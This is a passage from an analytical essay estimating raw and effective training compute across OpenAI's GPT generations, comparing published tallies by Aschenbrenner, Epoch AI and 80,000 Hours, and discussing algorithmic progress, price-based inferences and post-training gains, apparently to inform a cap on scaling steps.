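| Halving every 4.5 months | 11.8× | 880× |

Brown and colleagues' account supports Aschenbrenner. They describe their approach as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the dataset and the length of training. They used the same architecture, except that in alternate layers each token attends only to some of the earlier ones. Attention was at most 1.4% of GPT-3's compute by the formula above, so this can't have saved much. When Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced a small GPT-2 in 2024, the only change to the model he could think of between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was a context window twice as long (quoted in Willison 2024).

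GPT-3's developers also call recent algorithmic innovation in language models "enormous" in their paper. They list half a dozen examples and explain that they stayed with a simpler design, though they thought the newer techniques would very likely improve GPT-3. This is a serious problem for the 325× figure, because a time trend credits each model with the methods the field had developed by its release date, and by the developers' own account they hadn't adopted many of them.

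The multiplier needn't be exactly 1, because OpenAI changed how it used data. GPT-2 trained on the same text perhaps dozens of times. GPT-3 had a dataset of about 500 billion tokens, some 50 times larger than WebText, and trained on most of its text at most once. Komatsuzaki compared ten passes over 45 million tokens with one pass over 450 million, and the models trained only on fresh text reached the same loss 1.9 to 3.3 times faster. The gain was smallest for the model with the most text per parameter, and GPT-2 had more than twice as much text per parameter as that model. Thomas found almost no difference between two passes over 3.2 billion tokens and one pass over 6.4 billion for a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Fresh text probably helped GPT-3, but by less than a factor of 3.3.

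This also means that two of the uncertainties partly cancel, so the effective step is somewhat better constrained than the raw step. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText for 100 passes, the raw step was only 42×, but much of GPT-2's compute went to text it had already been trained on many times, so switching to fresh text helped more. If it made 20 passes, the raw step was 210× and fresh text helped less.

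OpenAI also divided the compute differently between parameters and training tokens. Guided by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, it used 113 times as many parameters for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, but probably fewer training tokens. By the later Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-2 had roughly 14 times too many tokens and GPT-3 had about 12 times too few. The change therefore probably improved training efficiency little and may have reduced it.

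Scaling the previous section's general range down to 16 months would put the multiplier between 1.8× and 5.6×. But we know a good deal about how these two models were built, and that should count for more than a field-wide trend. A multiplier between 1× and 2× fits the evidence best, which makes the effective step about 75× to 150×, or roughly 2 OOMs. The 325× figure is possible, but mainly if GPT-2 used less compute than usually estimated, in which case the extra growth came from hardware.

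### Why the raw step was so large

Raw compute grew 75× in 16 months, or 1.4 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner puts the long-run trend for frontier models at about 0.5 OOMs a year, which would have given less than 5× over the same period. He attributes the difference to a compute overhang, in which far more hardware was available than anyone had yet used to train a language model. He describes OpenAI as going from a smaller experiment to using an entire data centre.

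The 2019 cost study estimates that GPT-2's training run cost between $12,902 and $43,008 at cloud prices. In June 2019, Komatsuzaki thought that simply scaling up was impractical because the best models already cost tens of thousands of dollars to train. Estimates for GPT-3's final run, a year later, range from about $2 million to $12 million.

Rahman and colleagues found that two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, each used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, two years before GPT-2 came out. That is at least 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-2. Language models did not reach a similar scale until 2020, mostly because nobody had chosen to spend that much on them.

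Kaplan and colleagues' results gave OpenAI a reason to do so. They found that when compute is well allocated, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, and that this held across many orders of magnitude. A 75× increase in compute should cut loss by about 19%. That made a large training run much less risky, and Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving.

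The hardware for a training run of GPT-3's size was also available. Microsoft announced in May 2020 that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. Brown and colleagues say only that they trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips in part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, which many people assume was this supercomputer. A V100 has a peak speed of roughly 120 trillion FLOP per second. At 25% of that speed, 10,000 V100s would finish GPT-3's training in about 12 days and GPT-2's in less than four hours.

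OpenAI couldn't repeat this increase on the same machines, because training with another 75× as much compute on those 10,000 chips, at the same efficiency, would take about two and a half years. To go much further, it would need more or better chips, or better algorithms, and new clusters take time and money to build. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is therefore a poor guide to how much compute normally grows between generations. Such a large increase was possible because GPT-2 had used so little of the hardware OpenAI could have bought or rented, and that hasn't been true of a frontier language model since.

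## From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months after GPT-3, and had to build a much larger cluster for it. The company has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders rely mainly on a leaked figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the raw step about 70×. The effective step is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its methods had improved. One widely used estimate is 948×, and the evidence below supports a range of roughly 250× to 2,400×.

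### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer pre-trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, along with further details of the dataset and training method. The report therefore contains none of the inputs needed to calculate raw compute, either by counting operations or from the hardware used.

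The system card, a safety document included in the same report, does say that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", seven months before its release. OpenAI's launch page says the company had spent two years rebuilding its training software and had designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure.

The report also has a chart of loss against compute, but OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the axis, so the chart shows only ratios. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods and 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. It fitted the curve L = a × C^b + c to their losses, where L is loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are constants, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately.

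With this curve, OpenAI could calculate the effective step almost directly by measuring GPT-3's loss on the same test text and finding the point on the curve with that loss. If that point were at 1/800 of GPT-4's compute, the effective step would be 800×, at least on that text, which was OpenAI's own code. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's loss on this test.

### Rebuilding GPT-4's compute from leaked figures

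The usual estimate goes back to July 2023, when the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They wrote that OpenAI had wanted to scale up 100× from GPT-3. The training details that circulated after the article came out were 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so the middle of each range gives

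25,000 chips × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 95 days × 86,400 s/day × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The low and high ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the leaked total was 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. At a dollar per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $57 million.

The inputs to the estimate are less certain than the total. In a later article, SemiAnalysis repeated 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days but gave the number of chips as about 20,000, which would require 40–44% utilisation. According to the leaked account, utilisation was low because frequent failures forced OpenAI to restart from saved checkpoints, but OpenAI called the run "(for us at least!) unprecedentedly stable". These accounts could both be true if earlier runs were even less stable.

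Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and training time, and marks the figure "Low-precision". Other sources give similar training times. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses 90 to 100 days, and an Epoch AI study of whether scaling can continue to 2030 mentions speculation of about 100 days. These figures probably all come from the same leak, so their agreement is little evidence that they are correct.

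Two other estimates are somewhat more independent of the leak. Around the time of GPT-4's launch, before the leak, one outsider took a figure of 25,000 chips from a JP Morgan note, assumed 90 days at 50% utilisation, and got about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Later, the developer Inflection reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes this model used at least 10^25 FLOP, as its predecessor did, which would imply at least 2.5 × 10^25 for GPT-4. But Inflection may have taken its GPT-4 figure from the leak.

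Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives a range of 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute, citing Epoch AI. With 25,000 chips at 34% utilisation, the low end would take 35 days and the high end 175 days. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on the same supercomputer about a year before GPT-4's launch and finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If GPT-3.5 was done by mid-March 2022, that left at most about five and a half months for GPT-4. The high end would have taken up all of that time unless utilisation was higher than the leaked 34%.

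The schedule also rules out much of the error range for Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate. Epoch AI labels the estimate "Speculative", which allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 and puts the upper limit at 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Running 25,000 chips at 50% utilisation for five and a half months would give less than a tenth of that.

Dividing 2.15 × 10^25 by GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP gives a raw step of about 68×, or 1.8 OOMs. The ends of Aschenbrenner's range give about 25× and 130×, or 1.4 and 2.1 OOMs.

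We can also break the 70× down by source. The GPT-3 column below assumes that OpenAI used a whole cluster of 10,000 V100 chips, which it hasn't confirmed:

| Factor | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5× |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 125 trillion | 312 trillion | 2.5× |
| Utilisation | 25% | 34% | 1.4× |
| Training time | 12 days | 95 days | 7.9× |

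On these assumptions, the longer run accounted for nearly half of the increase in logarithmic terms. Running for longer is cheaper than building a bigger cluster, but developers can't keep extending runs. Another 7.9× increase in duration would make the run last about two years. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely, since developers will want to stop and adopt better methods.

A 70× increase over the 33 months between releases is about 0.67 OOMs a year. This is half the pace of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but above the 0.5 OOMs a year that Aschenbrenner gives as the long-run trend, which would have produced about 24× over the same period.

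### Adding better algorithms

The 948× figure comes from the same spreadsheet as the 325× figure for GPT-2 to GPT-3. It is the product of a raw step of about 67× and an algorithmic multiplier of about 14×. The spreadsheet's assumed rate of progress is 3× a year, which over 33 months would give a multiplier of 20× and an effective step of about 1,370×. The 14× multiplier corresponds to about 29 months at that rate.

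So the dates make a difference, and there are several reasonable choices. GPT-4's methods can't be newer than August 2022, so counting up to its release in March 2023 credits it with seven months of progress that came too late. GPT-3's training also ended before its release, probably in early 2020, though OpenAI hasn't given the date. The consistent comparison is from the end of one training run to the end of the other, which is about 30 months if GPT-3 finished in February 2020. The table applies Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months, and the ends of its 95% interval, to each choice of dates:

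| Period counted | Months | Halving every 14.3 months | Halving every 8.4 months | Halving every 4.5 months | Effective step at 8.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's release to GPT-4's release | 33 | 5× | 15× | 160× | 1,060× |
| End of training to end of training | 30 | 4.3× | 12× | 100× | 830× |
| GPT-3's release to the end of GPT-4's training | 26 | 3.5× | 8.6× | 55× | 600× |

At the central halving time, the effective step ranges from 600× to 1,060× depending on the dates used. The rate of progress is a much larger source of uncertainty, since the multiplier varies by a factor of about 30 within the top row alone. If we also use the full range for raw compute, the effective step in the top row ranges from about 125× to 21,000×.

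What outsiders know about GPT-4 narrows this down. The evidence suggests that OpenAI passed over many available methods when it trained GPT-3, but not when it trained GPT-4. The leaked details suggest that OpenAI followed the Chinchilla rebalancing published in 2022, which should have saved 3× to 4× in compute. Patel and Wong also report that GPT-4 is a sparse model, or mixture of experts, which should have saved at least another 1.25×.

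Together, these two changes suggest a multiplier of at least about 4×, before any gain from better data or unpublished methods. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as long periods of small refinements between rare large advances. They put the gain from published methods since the first Transformers at 9.6×, excluding sparsity and better data. This makes a multiplier near 100× unlikely unless OpenAI had made very large unpublished advances.

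Aschenbrenner reaches a somewhat higher figure. He estimates that better algorithms contributed 1–2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He treats the move to GPT-3 as almost pure scaling, which puts all of that gain in the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a multiplier of 10× to 100×. In a footnote, he notes that GPT-4 finished training in 2022, which leaves about two years of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year. He calls the resulting 1 OOM "a conservative lower bound", but it works better as a central estimate because it assumes the average rate of progress.

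A multiplier of 5× to 25× seems reasonable, with a midpoint of about 11×. Multiplying the midpoint by the raw step of 70× gives an effective step of about 800×. If the errors in raw compute and in the multiplier are independent, the range is roughly 250× to 2,400×, or 2.4 to 3.4 OOMs. The spreadsheet's 948× is well within this range.

### What the launch price can tell us

Aschenbrenner also tries to infer the algorithmic share from prices. He notes that GPT-4 cost about the same at launch as GPT-3 did, although it was far more capable. From this he makes a naive estimate that roughly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, came from better algorithms.

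The argument depends on how a model's size affects the cost of running it. The Chinchilla rule scales parameters and data equally, so the parameter count grows with the square root of compute. The cost per token is roughly proportional to the parameter count, so without better methods, a model with 100 times the effective compute should cost about 10 times as much per token. If the price stays the same, better methods must have offset the increase.

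Suppose that better methods cut the cost of running a model by the same factor m as they cut the cost of training it. If R is the raw step and p is the new model's price divided by the old one's, then

p = √(R × m) / m, so m = R / p²

If the price doesn't change, p is 1 and m equals R, so better algorithms contributed as much as raw compute, which is Aschenbrenner's "half". A raw step of 70× would then mean a multiplier of 70× and an effective step of 4,900×. That is well above the range in the previous section, and the total gain from algorithms would be almost as large as the most that Aschenbrenner allows.

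The formula also squares the price ratio, so the result depends heavily on which prices we compare. Aschenbrenner uses $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, which is close to OpenAI's first price plans from October 2020. According to The Next Web, those plans worked out to $40 or $50 per million tokens within a monthly allowance and $60 or $80 beyond it. For GPT-4, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

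But by the time GPT-4 came out, GPT-3 was much cheaper. In *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022), OpenAI announced that it would cut the price of the largest GPT-3 model from $60 to $20 per million tokens in September 2022, because its teams had made the models more efficient to run. Comparing both models' prices in March 2023 is fairer, because GPT-4 presumably benefited from the same improvements in serving models. It also changes the answer a great deal:

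| Prices compared, per million tokens | GPT-4's price relative to GPT-3's | Implied multiplier | Implied effective step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 input ($30), GPT-3 in 2020 ($60) | 0.5× | 280× | 20,000× |
| GPT-4 output ($60), GPT-3 in 2020 ($60) | 1× | 70× | 4,900× |
| GPT-4 input ($30), GPT-3 in March 2023 ($20) | 1.5× | 31× | 2,200× |
| GPT-4 output ($60), GPT-3 in March 2023 ($20) | 3× | 8× | 540× |

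The bottom two rows fit the other evidence much better, but the results vary too widely for the method to establish much. OpenAI also charged twice as much for a version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts. Using that version's prices would divide each implied multiplier by four.

Aschenbrenner calls the calculation "very naive" and says it is only a rough illustration. Some improvements make a model cheaper to run but not to train, and others make it cheaper to train without reducing the number of parameters. He argues that prices are still informative because many improvements lower both costs.

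Chinchilla rebalancing can save more on running a model than on training it. A rebalanced model with GPT-3's ability would need almost 3× less compute to train, but it would have 30 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, so it should be nearly 6× cheaper to run. Comparing the models' prices would therefore overstate the saving in training compute.

OpenAI also seems to have designed GPT-4 to be cheap to run. Patel and Wong argue that the cost of training hardly matters to companies like OpenAI, and that the main constraint is the cost of serving a model to users. They credit GPT-4's sparse design for its low price relative to its size of more than a trillion parameters. If a developer designs a model to meet a target price, the model will tend to end up near that price, however much of its progress came from algorithms. Newer chips and changes in profit margins affect prices too.

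### GPT-3.5 and the step that users saw

The GPT-3.5 family of models came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI says it trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of its new system, then fixed some bugs before training GPT-4. The first version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, so many users compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 rather than with the GPT-3 of 2020. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

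The best available estimate of this smaller step comes from *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. It puts GPT-4 at 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute above GPT-3.5, meaning that GPT-3.5 was about as good as a model trained efficiently with 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4. The post starts from an estimate that GPT-3.5 used about 10× less compute and notes that its price per token was about 20× lower. It takes this to suggest that OpenAI made GPT-3.5 about 10 times smaller than GPT-4 and trained it for about as long, which is longer than is most efficient for a model of that size. Some of GPT-3.5's compute would then have been less productive, making the effective gap a little wider than 10×.

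Price is weak evidence of a model's size or training compute here too, because it can fall tenfold within a few months. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 per million tokens when OpenAI offered it to developers in early 2023, and GPT-4 cost 15 to 30 times as much. But ITPro's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT API for businesses at competitive price* reports that other GPT-3.5 models cost ten times as much as Turbo, and that OpenAI said it had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December 2022. GPT-4 cost only 1.5 to 3 times as much as those other GPT-3.5 models.

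If we accept the Redwood estimate, the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 splits into two parts:

| | GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw step | about 7× | about 10× | about 70× |
| Effective step | 27–80× | 10–30× | about 800× |

The first effective step is the total divided by the second step, so it is affected by the uncertainty in both. Still, the table shows that the size of a "step" depends on which releases we compare. A cap on growth between whole-number generations would apply to the full 800×, while a cap on growth between consecutive released models would apply to two much smaller increases.

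The second increase, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, still raised scores substantially on many tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the 90th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. The Redwood Research post estimates that the average improvement across several exams was about one standard deviation of human test takers' scores.

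Other results barely changed. Both models scored 2 out of 5 on an AP English Language exam, and both ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. In OpenAI's comparison, people shown both models' answers to the same prompts preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation.

These figures also leave out a change that users of the original GPT-3 noticed. OpenAI had trained that model only to predict text, whereas it had also post-trained ChatGPT with human feedback to follow instructions. Aschenbrenner cites an OpenAI experiment in which human raters liked a small model with this kind of post-training as much as a model over 100 times larger without it. But OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions with and without post-training. Effective compute is therefore a better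 guide to how much exam scores improved than to how much more useful the models became.

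## Two tallies of the whole rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Two published tallies cover the whole rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner counts 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, or about 30,000× to 1,000,000×. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives about 300,000×, or 5.5 OOMs. The totals agree, but the tallies divide the rise differently between the step to GPT-3 and the step to GPT-4, and this division matters more than the total for setting a cap.

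### The tallies line by line

Aschenbrenner starts from Epoch AI's compute estimates and gets 3,000× to 10,000× more raw compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The estimates in his table give 2,000× at the low end, so he seems to have rounded up. He then adds 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms.

The 80,000 Hours figure comes from the spreadsheet that also contains the 325× and 948× estimates for the two steps. Their product is about 308,000×, which combines a 5,000× increase in raw compute with a 62× gain from better algorithms. According to the article, the chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 about 300,000 times in the same period, which works out to one every 26 seconds.

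| OOMs | Aschenbrenner | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 2 | 1.9 |
| Algorithms, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 0 | 0.6 |
| **Effective step to GPT-3** | **about 2** | **2.5** |
| Raw compute, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1.5–2 | 1.8 |
| Algorithms, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1–2 | 1.2 |
| **Effective step to GPT-4** | **2.5–4** | **3.0** |
| **Whole rise** | **4.5–6** | **5.5** |

The two tallies have matching raw compute figures but differ on algorithmic progress between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The spreadsheet applies its usual 3× a year, while Aschenbrenner treats that step as a plain scale-up. On his figures, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was between 3 and 100 times larger than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In the spreadsheet, it was about 3 times larger.

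The top of his range doesn't fit his own account very well. He gets 2 OOMs of algorithmic gain by applying a trend of 0.5 OOMs a year to all four years, including the 16 months before GPT-3, when he thinks there was almost none. The same trend gives only 1.4 OOMs over the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That correction makes the second step 2.5 to 3.4 OOMs and the whole rise 4.5 to 5.4.

That corrected range for the second step is very close to the range of 250× to 2,400× that the evidence about GPT-4 supports. If we take about 100× for the first step and 800× for the second, the whole rise is about 80,000×, or 4.9 OOMs. The spreadsheet's total is nearly four times larger, mostly because of its higher figure for GPT-3.

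### The rule of 500× per generation

The spreadsheet uses this total for a rule of thumb that effective compute grows about 500× per generation, and applies the rule to project later models. The figure is close to the geometric mean of the two steps, √308,000 ≈ 555. On average, each step combined a 71× increase in raw compute with a 7.8× gain from algorithms.

An average of the two steps can be far from both. The middle of Aschenbrenner's range, 5.25 OOMs, gives a similar average of about 420× per step, but he estimates the first step at about 100× and the second, at the middle of its range, at about 1,800×.

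The rule also doesn't account for time. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows 4× a year and that algorithmic progress makes that compute 3× more effective each year, so effective compute grows 12× a year. At that pace, a 500× generation would take two and a half years, and repeating the whole 308,000× rise would take just over five. The original rise took four years because the step to GPT-3 was far ahead of the trend.

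### Why a cap needs the division

One natural cap would forbid any step larger than the largest developers have already taken, because the world has at least some experience of steps up to that size. We can't work out the size of that largest step from the total alone. If two steps multiply to 308,000×, the larger must be at least 555×, but it could be far more.

If the spreadsheet is right about the total and Aschenbrenner is right that GPT-3 had no algorithmic gain, the first step would be 75× and the second about 4,100×. This could happen if OpenAI ignored the better methods available in 2020 and adopted them all for GPT-4. A cap equal to the largest past step would then be about 4,100× instead of 948×, even though the total rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is the same.

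If OpenAI never adopted the methods it had passed over, the early gain drops out of the total instead of moving to another step. The second step, which is the largest, stays at 948×, but the total falls to about 71,000×.

### How much the agreement is worth

The two totals are not independent. Both take their raw compute from Epoch AI, and 80,000 Hours says Epoch AI's datasets "underpin" its article. The two also use nearly the same rate of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner uses 0.5 OOMs a year, citing a study of image recognition and Epoch AI's work on language models. 80,000 Hours says the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, which is also 0.5 OOMs a year.

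An error in these inputs would therefore move both totals in the same direction. If GPT-2 trained on its dataset for 20 passes instead of about 45, both totals are more than 2× too low. If algorithms improved by only 1.5× a year, as small-scale experiments with public methods suggest, the multiplier over the four years was about 5× and the total about 26,000×, or 4.4 OOMs, just below the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range.

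*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a check independent of Epoch AI's trend for algorithms. Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell roughly 600× in seven years. The post attributes about 6× of this to cheaper hardware, which leaves about 100×. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year would have produced about 2,200× over the same period.

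A gain of 100× in seven years is 1.9× a year, or about 15× over the four years to GPT-4. That is 1.2 OOMs, near the bottom of Aschenbrenner's 1 to 2 and well below the spreadsheet's 1.8. This estimate may be too high, because it uses the highest estimate of GPT-2's cost and because, by the post's guess, 2.5× of the gain came from running the hardware more efficiently, which belongs with raw compute. It could also be too low, because some innovations help mainly at large scale and a model this small would miss them.

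### What both tallies leave out

Both totals describe base models, meaning models as they come out of pre-training. Aschenbrenner puts the other improvements in a separate category that he calls "unhobbling". His idea is that a base model has abilities that it can't use until developers remove some obvious handicap. He gives these examples:

- **Human feedback.** OpenAI used this kind of post-training for ChatGPT.
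- **Chain-of-thought prompting.** A user asks the model to work through a problem step by step, which he says can be worth more than 10× effective compute on mathematics and reasoning.
- **Scaffolding.** A program has one copy of a model plan, another propose solutions and another criticise them. On a set of coding problems, GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it.
- **Tools.** ChatGPT gained a web browser and the ability to run code.
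- **Longer context.** GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once and GPT-4 up to 32,000. A small model that can read all the relevant material may beat a much larger one that can't.

He also cites tests by METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a model to act on its own. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of them, GPT-4 as released completed 20%, and a later version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding completed nearly 40%. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, which would have mixed in gains from pre-training.

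Only the first of those two increases is part of the rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because the second came after GPT-4's release. Several of Aschenbrenner's other examples also came after the release, such as the software agent Devin, which raised GPT-4's score on real programming tasks from about 2% to between 14% and 23%.

For the size of these gains, he cites a survey that he summarises as finding 5× to 30× on many benchmarks. The survey is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and one of its four authors worked at Epoch AI. They ran no experiments of their own. They took published results and looked for cases where a small model with some technique beat a larger model without it. Most techniques were worth more than 5× and some more than 20×, but the gains varied enormously from task to task:

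| Technique | Where it helped most | Where it helped less | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human demonstrations and feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions | no gain on many language benchmarks | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | no gain on translation | unchanged |
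| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9× on several benchmarks | smaller gains with newer models | up to 10× |
| Scaffolding for coding (LATS) | over 10× on coding problems | no estimate where a plain model can't do the task | about 80× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26× on mathematics problems | tested on one benchmark | 200× |

Training a model to use one of these techniques typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so the gains hardly show up in raw compute. Some of the techniques need much more compute each time someone uses the model. A developer who uses 200 times more compute on every answer has partly moved the compute burden from training to use.

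Aschenbrenner thinks the unhobbling gains together are at least roughly as large as those from compute and from algorithms. The survey supports only part of this. A gain of 5× to 30× is 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, which is similar to his figure for algorithms but far below the 3.5 to 4 OOMs from raw compute. The gains from several techniques would have to multiply to match raw compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that they don't multiply when the techniques are applied to the same task, but had too little data to check.

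### Whether such gains can be expressed in compute

Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as compute and algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists human feedback, long reasoning, tools and the ability to handle images as changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". One critic of *Situational Awareness* objects that its OOMs mix a measurable quantity, FLOP, with unmeasurable ones.

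The difficulty shows up in the arithmetic. If a larger model used k times more compute than a smaller one and scored d points higher, and a technique raises the smaller model's score by g points, then

compute-equivalent gain ≈ k^(g/d)

This assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In one of the survey's cases, 200 times more compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. Improving how the answer-checking model was trained added 8 points, equivalent to 200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times more compute.

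If 200 times more compute had added only 2 points, the same 8-point improvement would be worth 200^4, or 1.6 billion, times more compute. The estimate would be higher only because scaling helped less on that task. As the number of points added by scaling approaches zero, the estimated gain becomes infinite. Davidson and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million times for one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, and they call some of these estimates implausibly high.

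For some tasks the calculation isn't possible. A base model that can only output text can't browse the web or run a program, however much compute a developer uses to pre-train it. Davidson and colleagues agree that the measure is meaningless in such cases, so they give no figure for many kinds of scaffolding.

Many tasks do improve steadily with compute, and for those a researcher can estimate how much pre-training would have produced the same score. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* does this for o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The paper estimates the pre-training compute needed to match o1's score, as Epoch AI does for models with undisclosed compute, then divides by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the ratio is about 9×.

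Epoch AI's estimates run from 1× to 100× across the models and tests it examined, with a central figure of about 10×. Roughly 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from training and half from letting the model think for longer when answering. Epoch AI also warns that the larger equivalents may describe training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

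The resulting number holds only for the test that produced it. GPT-4's gain from post-training was 1× on multiple-choice exams. The survey puts InstructGPT's gain at over 3,900× on instruction following, but calls this too optimistic because the training directly targeted what the raters scored. Adding a single post-training figure to the 4.5 to 6 OOMs would hide this difference, so both totals are best read as estimates for pre-training alone.

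## From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4.5 probably used 10 to 13 times as much raw training compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 only about 2.5 times as much. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on many practical tasks, because OpenAI had found better methods and put far more effort into reinforcement learning. Estimates of the increase in effective compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 range from under 10 times to several hundred times, depending on which of those gains they include.

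### What the earlier pattern predicted

OpenAI had scaled up training compute by around 100× with each whole-number release, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The increases in raw compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were closer to 75× and 70×. Another step of 70× to 100× would have put GPT-5 at 1.5 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The spreadsheet behind the 500× rule lists 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, or 10^28 of effective compute, along with a training cost of $2 billion, 17 trillion parameters and 84 trillion tokens.

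A model of that size wasn't due in 2025 by the spreadsheet's own trend, in which the largest training run grows 4× a year, to 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 10^27 in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. Over the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, that compounds to 49×, which would raise GPT-4's training compute to almost exactly 10^27 FLOP. The prediction was therefore reasonable at 5× a year and about a year early at 4×.

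OpenAI would have struggled to do such a run in any case. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He says the run would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months, which he calls "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also has to serve users and run experiments. Even half might not have been enough, since 250,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, would deliver 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

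The old pattern of releasing a model 100 times larger every two years requires a developer to have 10 times more hardware capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. With three years between releases, the developer would need almost 5 times more each year, which might be feasible.

### How large GPT-4.5 was

OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5's scale don't all measure the same thing. The first version of the system card, published with the model (OpenAI, 2025), calls it the company's largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". That is literally a claim about efficiency, although the sentence seems to be about size. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025), credits the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations", and ends by saying that every new order of magnitude of compute brings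 new capabilities.

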